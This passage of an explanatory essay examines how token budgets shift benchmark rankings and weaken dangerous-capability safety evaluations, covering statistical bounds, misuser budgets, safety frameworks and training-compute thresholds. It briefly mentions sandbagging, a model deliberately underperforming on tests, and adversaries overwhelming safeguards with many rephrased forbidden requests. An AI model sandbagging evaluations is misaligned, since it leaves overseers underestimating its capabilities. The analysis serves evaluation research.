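A different budget can also change which model comes first. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four publicly downloadable models at limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. The table shows the leader on each benchmark at four of the seven limits. An asterisk marks a lead over second place that is not statistically significant.

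| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2%* | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4% | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8%* |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Llama 3 8B, 7.1%* | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0%* |

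GPT-OSS 20B, the newest of the four models, leads on every benchmark at the largest token limit but on none at 256 tokens. It reasons at length before it answers, so a short limit often cuts it off. The reversal is clearest on GSM8K, where Llama leads significantly at 256 tokens and GPT-OSS does at 1,024 and above. On the other two benchmarks, GPT-OSS's lead at the largest limit could be due to chance.

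An unfinished answer counts as wrong, which lowers some models' scores much more than others'. Even with 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B did not finish about 60% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the MATH-500 questions that all four models finished at that limit, Qwen-3 scored highest, at 86.7%, but GPT-OSS leads on the full set because it finishes more often. GPT-OSS is the better choice for someone who needs an answer within 4,096 tokens, while Qwen-3 might be better for someone who can allow more.

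Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that models sometimes answer a question correctly under a lower limit but incorrectly under a higher one, even when they had finished the first answer. A finished answer should stay the same under a higher limit, because the limit only cuts text off and the researchers had turned off random sampling. Small inconsistencies in how the provider runs the models may explain some of these cases, so the cases are weak evidence that a larger budget harms reasoning.

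The largest of these limits is only about one six-hundredth of AISI's low cap for agents, and the models answered single questions without tools. Among the frontier agents in McFadyen and colleagues' study, newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets and to finish with higher scores. A larger budget probably changes the gap in scores between those generations more often than their ranking, though there are exceptions, such as o1 and its successors, whose curves cross on METR's chart.

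Rankings can also change by chance. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different methods rank models from few or many trials per question. With one trial, the best methods reached a rank correlation of about 0.86. If there are no ties, that means about 7% of model pairs are in the wrong order, or about 13 of the 190 pairs among 20 models. If two models swap places between budgets after one run per task, the evaluator should repeat the runs at both budgets before concluding that the budget caused the swap.

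### Limits that evaluators don't report

Readers often can't check whether published scores were obtained with matching budgets. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources and found that they often left out token and cost limits, as well as other settings.

| Setting | Sources that don't document it |
|---|---|
| Turn limit | 57 of 61 (93%) |
| Cost limit | 57 of 61 (93%) |
| Time limit | 47 of 61 (77%) |
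| Token budget | 42 of 61 (69%) |
| Number of runs per task | 34 of 61 (56%) |
| Number of submissions per run | 28 of 61 (46%) |

The 69% includes some sources that state a different kind of limit. Most of the Terminal-Bench sources, for instance, give a time limit but no token budget. Documentation is sparsest for SWE-Bench Pro, where 17 of the 20 sources give no limit on tokens, turns, time or cost. Most of these are developers' announcements of new models, and people commonly compare the figures in such announcements to see how much one generation improved on the last.

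Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began their audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, after repeatedly finding two papers that reported different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, often with nothing in either to explain why. Their checklist for agent benchmark papers includes the scaffold, the inference settings and the costs.

Readers can easily overlook a token limit even when it is documented. Epoch AI tested o3-mini on FrontierMath in March 2025 with a limit of 100,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro that November with a limit of 1 million. A chart with both scores would combine the effects of the newer model and the tenfold larger budget into a single improvement. A reader who knows the limits can see the mismatch but can't correct for it without knowing how each model's success rate changes with the budget.

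## What low-budget results can support in safety and policy decisions

Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous capabilities to decide whether the models need stronger safeguards. When a model fails such a test, an evaluator may conclude that the risk is low. If $B$ is the token budget of the test, that conclusion rests on two premises:

1. The model failed with $B$ tokens.
2. People who might misuse the model won't spend more than $B$ tokens on a task, or more tokens wouldn't help them.

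The reasoning also assumes that the test resembles the harmful task closely enough for failure at one to predict failure at the other.

AISI illustrates the danger of relying on low-budget results with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose a developer has decided that a 20% success rate calls for stronger safeguards. A test with 2 million tokens would put the model well below that threshold, but it would be well above the threshold for anyone who used 25 times as many tokens.

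### What ten failures show

If a model's true success rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible, which statisticians call a 95% one-sided upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The table applies the formula to a single task and uses AISI's average cost of about $10 for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens.

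| Runs, all failures | Success rates still plausible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% | $100 |
| 59 | up to 5% | $590 |
| 299 | up to 1% | $2,990 |

Testing many tasks doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model fails all ten runs at each of 50 tasks. The 500 failures show that its average success rate is probably below 0.6%. But its success rate on one of the tasks could be 26%, because that would raise the average by only about half a percentage point. This matters because someone who wants to misuse the model may need it to succeed at only one task.

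These bounds hold only for the budget tested. If the model in AISI's illustration had a 5% chance of solving a given task with 2 million tokens and a 30% chance with 50 million, ten runs at the smaller budget would all fail about 60% of the time, compared with about 3% at the larger budget.

Extra short runs can sometimes replace long ones. Ten runs of 50 million tokens use as many tokens as 250 runs of 2 million. If each short run has a 5% chance of success, at least one of the 250 would almost certainly succeed. But a 5% average can also mean that the model always solves 5 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 95. Repeating the short runs would then reveal nothing about the 25 tasks that it could solve with more tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues found that successful runs at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the second case is probably more realistic for many tasks.

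A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to its token budget. It may refuse a dangerous request or deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for handling severe risks, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it either tries to work around the sandbagging or assumes a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

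### What misusers can afford

Ten runs of 50 million tokens each, at $10 a run, cost about $100, so a cap of 2.5 million tokens can't represent the most a determined individual would spend. The severe harms OpenAI has in mind are the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The price of a longer run would hardly deter someone attempting harm on that scale.

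High costs limit people who need a model for many tasks much more than people who need it for only a few. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that someone could use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference compute on a handful of important tasks. He applies the same reasoning to the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. If running the model is the main expense, stealing the weights saves little for a thief who wants to run it at scale, but for a thief with a few specific tasks, using more inference compute makes more models worth stealing.

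Evaluators can also estimate a misuser's budget from what success would be worth. An attempt pays on average if the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. If a crime would bring in $50,000, a $1,000 attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds 2%. Cerruti uses this reasoning in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* to argue that evaluators should expect some adversaries to spend heavily. This reasoning doesn't cover people who want to cause harm for its own sake, since they may accept a loss.

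Even a correct estimate of misusers' budgets goes out of date. AISI notes that capabilities that are too expensive now may become accessible as the cost per token falls. Ruiloba Portilla's more cautious estimate is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 27 a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost about $370 next year. A safety claim that depends on the price of compute should therefore include a date for rechecking it.

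A developer can make the first half of premise 2 more likely to hold by limiting how much each customer can use a hosted model. These limits work less well against people with several accounts, and they don't work once the weights are public.

### A curve that stays at zero

The second half of premise 2 is that more tokens wouldn't help, because the model's success curve is flat beyond $B$. McFadyen and colleagues measured something close to this on HealthBench, where every model levelled off before the cap. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is what AISI calls "a lower bound, not the ceiling of the model's capability".

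A curve that stays at zero is weak evidence of a plateau, even though it is flat. On The Last Ones, for example, no model completed the full attack within 30 million tokens, but some did with more.

Partial credit helps to show whether extra tokens are useful to a model that never finishes a task. If the model completes 4 of 32 steps with 1 million tokens, 9 with 10 million and 14 with 50 million, it is making progress. If it completes the same four steps every time, extra tokens probably aren't helping, though a better scaffold might still get it past the fifth step.

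### When the previous generation's budget misleads

Evaluators have a sensible reason to keep an old token budget, since more tokens used to add little, but that finding may not hold for a new model. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants stronger safeguards for any model that can reach 20%.

| | 1M tokens | 10M tokens | 100M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Newer model | 6% | 18% | 30% |

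The developer tests the older model at all three budgets, finds that a hundred times more tokens add only 2 points, and limits future tests to 1 million tokens. This limit barely lowers the older model's score, but the newer model then scores 6%, which looks like slow progress and leaves a comfortable margin, even though the model can reach 30% with more tokens.

A safety margin based on the older model would fail for the same reason. A developer who knew that extra tokens had added 2 points to the older model's success rate might lower the alarm threshold from 20% to 15%, and the newer model still wouldn't trigger it. The developer would need to know how quickly the newer model's success rate rises with budget, which a test at 1 million tokens can't show.

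This risk is greatest on tasks where newer models gain more from larger budgets, such as AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. A developer can't assume that dangerous biology or manipulation tasks behave like any of the benchmarks in AISI's studies.

Reusing an old budget is safe in some cases. If the new model passes the threshold with 1 million tokens, a larger budget can't reverse that result. The old budget is also adequate if tests at larger budgets show that the new model levels off as well, or if the developer can prevent anyone from exceeding the old budget. Someone who only wants to know what customers can get for 50 cents should keep testing at 50 cents.

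### What small budgets show well

A capability that needs few tokens is cheap, fast and available to many people. For example, $10,000 pays for 20,000 attempts at a harmful task if each attempt costs $0.50, but only 1,000 if each costs $10. Results from small budgets are therefore more informative about widespread misuse, and results from large budgets about what a few well-funded people could do.

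Ord argues that high running costs would reduce a very capable system's immediate effect on the world and might give policymakers and safety researchers time to study it. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute for each task, the same chips can complete only 1% as many tasks. Long runs also give a provider many chances to notice what its model is doing. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days.

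Someone who can keep trying may need fewer tokens in total with a small budget per attempt. Suppose the model in AISI's illustration has the same success rate on every task. With 2 million tokens per attempt and 5% success, it needs 20 attempts on average, or 40 million tokens. With 50 million tokens per attempt and 30% success, it needs 3.3 attempts on average and up to 167 million tokens. A misuser would choose the short attempts, and the test at 2 million tokens would already have shown that they can succeed. The large budget is more useful when each failure carries a risk, such as alerting the victim, or when no short attempt can succeed.

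Success in a test also doesn't mean a model will cause harm in the world. Someone trying to misuse it has to get access to the model, get past its safeguards, choose a target, avoid detection and carry out whatever steps the model can't. OpenAI therefore treats capability and risk separately. It can still release a model that reaches its High threshold, but only once adequate safeguards are in place.

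These are good reasons to publish small-budget results alongside large-budget ones. They are weaker reasons to skip the large-budget results, partly because a capability that is expensive to use today may become cheap later. Prices may fall, or developers may use a training method that Ord describes as iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, a developer boosts a model with extra inference compute, trains a new model to give the same results without it, and repeats the process.

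The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The final version reached a rating of about 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, far above the best humans, whose ratings are in the low 3,000s. Without search it reached 3,055, a professional level. Ord cautions that nobody has yet shown this process working on the same scale for language models. If it does work at that scale, a test with a large budget would preview what the next generation can do with a small one.

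### What safety frameworks and laws require

OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests models with the highest-capability settings and the best scaffolds available, to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, since better methods may appear later.

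Its section on measuring capabilities gives no figure for tokens, money or time. The wording makes the budget depend on the adversary, which seems right but leaves most of the decision open. The High threshold for biology concerns help for "novice" actors with basic technical training, while the Critical threshold concerns experts. The two groups may have very different resources, but even a novice could afford many runs at $10 each.

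The token budget also has a lot of influence because every covered model first goes through automated tests with preset warning levels. If a model stays below those levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached High or Critical and recommend no further action. The group can also order more expensive investigations, such as reviews by outside experts. But if the automated tests use too few tokens, a model may stay below the warning levels for that reason alone and never get the investigation that would have exposed the mistake.

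OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, goes a little further. It repeats that testing gives a lower bound, and it adds safety margins. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence that they had, when it couldn't rule that out. Under this practice, an inconclusive low-budget test is a reason for more caution.

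The same document says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it. This is reasonable, since a model might solve a simplified exercise and fail at the real task. But it means OpenAI relies on failures to rule out danger, and failures are the results that a small budget makes unreliable. OpenAI also documents foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A large drop in token prices would be a natural one to include.

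The EU framework consists of the AI Act and a Code of Practice that details the Act's requirements for the most advanced models. According to Ord, the Code requires developers to account for inference compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also uses capability thresholds. Its recommendations to the whole industry use them to mark when developers should adopt stronger protections. In April 2026, Anthropic published a clearer definition of its threshold for AI research and development. A clear definition makes a threshold easier to test, but the evaluator still has to decide how long to let the model try.

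OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It also concludes that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement. A larger compute budget could only have strengthened the evidence for the High ratings. The self-improvement finding is a negative one about long, open-ended work, so its strength depends much more on how much compute the models had.

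The other decision concerns Astra, which OpenAI first said might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that the model does reach that level. This shows that a developer's view of a model can change as testing continues. It isn't a direct example of a budget effect, because the additional evaluations may not have used larger token budgets.

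Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI could use the revision to state how evaluators should choose a budget.

### Proposals for safety evaluations

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in the abstract of his talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single scores hide trends relevant to safety. He wants evaluators to publish how performance changes with inference compute, and preparedness frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use".

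"Realistic" is hard to define. Assuming unlimited spending would lead evaluators to treat almost any model whose performance rises with compute as dangerous, while assuming a typical customer's spending would lead them to miss the rare person who spends far more. Evaluators can make their choice explicit by first naming the adversary, then converting that adversary's money and time into a token budget.

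Cerruti proposes that evaluators include compute in the threat model, assess risk at several levels of adversarial effort, and label each safety claim with the conditions under which it holds. For example, an evaluator might write on a label that a model failed a task in all 59 runs, using a named scaffold and 50 million tokens per run, and that the result covers an attacker who spends up to $60 per attempt at current prices. Readers could then see that the claim doesn't cover an attacker who can spend $10,000 per attempt.

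Cerruti's proposal also covers safeguards, which adversaries can attack with their own compute by generating many versions of a forbidden request or using another model to improve them. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of such requests and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may close the account long before the thousandth. But testing a safeguard with 20 prompts has the same weakness as testing a model with 2 million tokens, because the test stops long before a determined attacker would.

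Ord wants regulators to rely more on tests of specific capabilities that assume large inference budgets. He thinks this is possible under the AI Act, which lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. California's frontier AI law would not allow it, because that law identifies the models it covers by their training compute.

### Training-compute thresholds

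Regulators in the EU and California use training compute to decide which models receive special scrutiny. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training), and California sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. These rules work best if a model's capability depends mainly on its training. If users can add capability later with inference compute, a model below the threshold may perform like one above it.

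Ord gives the example of a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP. He doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon training-compute thresholds, because extra inference compute also helps the larger models and its benefits often level off. He considers adding a second, lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference compute, but worries that it would make the rules less clear.

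Ruiloba Portilla tested the concern in a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would require approval and oversight for training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP and prohibit those above $10^{24}$. Ord's hypothetical model would be exactly at the second limit.

The main estimate compares models trained with about $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP on the GPQA science questions. To score 70%, the models with less training compute needed 1.6 million output tokens, while the others needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude. The table shows how much inference compute each estimate of the gap implies for Ord's example, if the same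 exchange rate held from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP.

| Source of the exchange rate | Extra inference for a tenfold cut in training | Extra inference for a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's example | about 22 times | 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated gap | about 25 times | about 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | about 14 times | about 3,000 times |

The corrected figure is less reassuring for training thresholds, because in this example it means evading them would take about a fifth of the compute that the original figure implied. The correction doesn't overturn the broader finding, since both 1.2 and 1.4 fall within the range of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude that an earlier Epoch AI analysis gave for the exchange rate.

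Counting tokens probably overstates the gap in computation, because larger models usually do more computation per token. If the model with more training does three times as much per token, then a model with less training that uses 14 times as many tokens does only about five times as much computation overall. The adjustment can be much smaller. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only about 1.4 times as many parameters per token.

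The exchange rate also can't be extended indefinitely. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, performance levels off after a certain number of tokens, so a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP might never match one trained with $10^{27}$, however long it runs. But the data exclude repeated sampling, in which a user generates many answers and keeps the best. They also come mostly from science and mathematics questions, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. The result supports keeping training thresholds as a first filter, but not assuming that every model below them is safe at large inference budgets.

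Ruiloba Portilla considers iterated distillation the more serious challenge to MIRI's thresholds. Developers are building smaller models that are cheaper to run, and good training data is getting cheaper to generate. Those conditions would help a developer turn inference compute into better models without exceeding a training limit, but the data can't show whether any developer is doing this.

### Choosing a budget by cost per success

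An evaluator can choose a budget by calculating Irregular's cost per success (total cost divided by successes) at several budgets and finding where it is lowest. In the invented example below, 100 runs attempt a set of hard tasks, and a million tokens cost $0.20. Runs stop when they succeed, and failed runs use their whole budget.

| Budget per run | Successful runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
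|---|---|---|---|
| 1M tokens | 0 | $20 | no successes |
| 5M | 2 | $100 | $50 |
| 10M | 10 | $194 | $19 |
| 50M | 30 | $814 | $27 |
| 100M | 34 | $1,490 | $44 |

Successes are cheapest at a budget of 10 million tokens. AISI suggests that finding this point "can maximise capability estimation without overspending". That makes sense for an economic forecast, because a rational buyer who can retry would choose a budget near this point. An evaluator who looked only at results with a budget of 1 million tokens would wrongly conclude that success was unaffordable.

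A safety test that stops where the cost per success is lowest can stop too early. In this example, the success rate triples between 10 million and 50 million tokens, while the cost per success rises by less than half. Someone who gets only one chance would accept that increase for the higher success rate. The total also hides tasks that no run solves before 10 million tokens, and a longer run may be the only option for someone who needs one of them solved.

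The budget that gives the lowest cost per success also depends on the model. It may be larger for a newer model that keeps making progress for longer, so evaluators have to redraw the cost curve for each generation.

### Budgets large enough to be informative

AISI is working on a different rule, a "minimum informative budget", based on whether a model's reach (the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs) has stopped rising with more compute. Below that budget, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. AISI also reports reach and reliability at each budget so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too soon.

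To learn that reach has stopped rising, an evaluator has to test beyond the point where it stops. Saving each failed run and continuing it uses the least compute, because the early part doesn't have to be repeated. Suppose 40 tasks remain unsolved at 50 million tokens, and the model solves none of them when the evaluator continues the runs to 100 million. By the same formula as before, up to about 7% of similar unsolved tasks could still become solvable in that range. This is useful evidence of a plateau, but it covers only one doubling of the budget.

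An evaluator may not find a minimum informative budget for models that are still improving at the largest budget tested, as all ten models were on the capture-the-flag suite. AISI says that policymakers need accurate estimates of a model's ceiling, but if the model is still improving, the tests haven't reached its ceiling. In that case, it is more practical to base the budget on what an adversary could spend, because an evaluator can report what the model does for someone with $100, $10,000 or $1 million without knowing where its performance levels off.

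### Forecasts from cheaper runs

Most evaluators can't afford tests that cost $1 million per attempt, so they would like to predict the results from cheaper runs. AISI is developing methods to do this but has not yet published how far off their predictions are. One simple method is to plot a model's success rate against the logarithm of its inference budget and extend the curve as a straight line. A straight line roughly fits AISI's cyber results.

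Extrapolating to a larger budget can be quite uncertain when few runs succeed. Suppose 4 of 100 runs succeed within 1 million tokens and 10 succeed within 10 million. The tenfold increase added 6 points, so extending the straight line gives 16% at 100 million. But that gain comes from only six runs, and the true gain could plausibly be about 2 to 13 points. The forecast could therefore be about 12% to 23%, even before allowing for error in the starting value of 10%. If the safety threshold is 20%, the lower-budget runs aren't enough to determine whether the model will cross it.

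That range also depends on the line staying straight. It may flatten, as many success curves do, or steepen if the benchmark contains a group of tasks that need between 10 million and 100 million tokens. More runs at 10 million tokens would reduce the statistical error but couldn't show whether the line bends at higher budgets.

Another weakness of forecasts that reuse the shape of an older model's curve is that this shape seems to have changed between generations on some tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues found that older results are a poor guide to which additional tasks a new model will solve. This matters because a safety threshold often depends on a few such tasks.

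Evaluators can still use low-budget runs to decide where to use more compute. If a forecast stays far below the threshold under both a straight-line extrapolation and a steeper one, a few long runs may be enough to check it. If the plausible range includes the threshold, evaluators can continue the failed runs up to the relevant adversary's budget. If that is too expensive, the developer can follow OpenAI's stated practice and treat the threshold as crossed until someone can rule that out.
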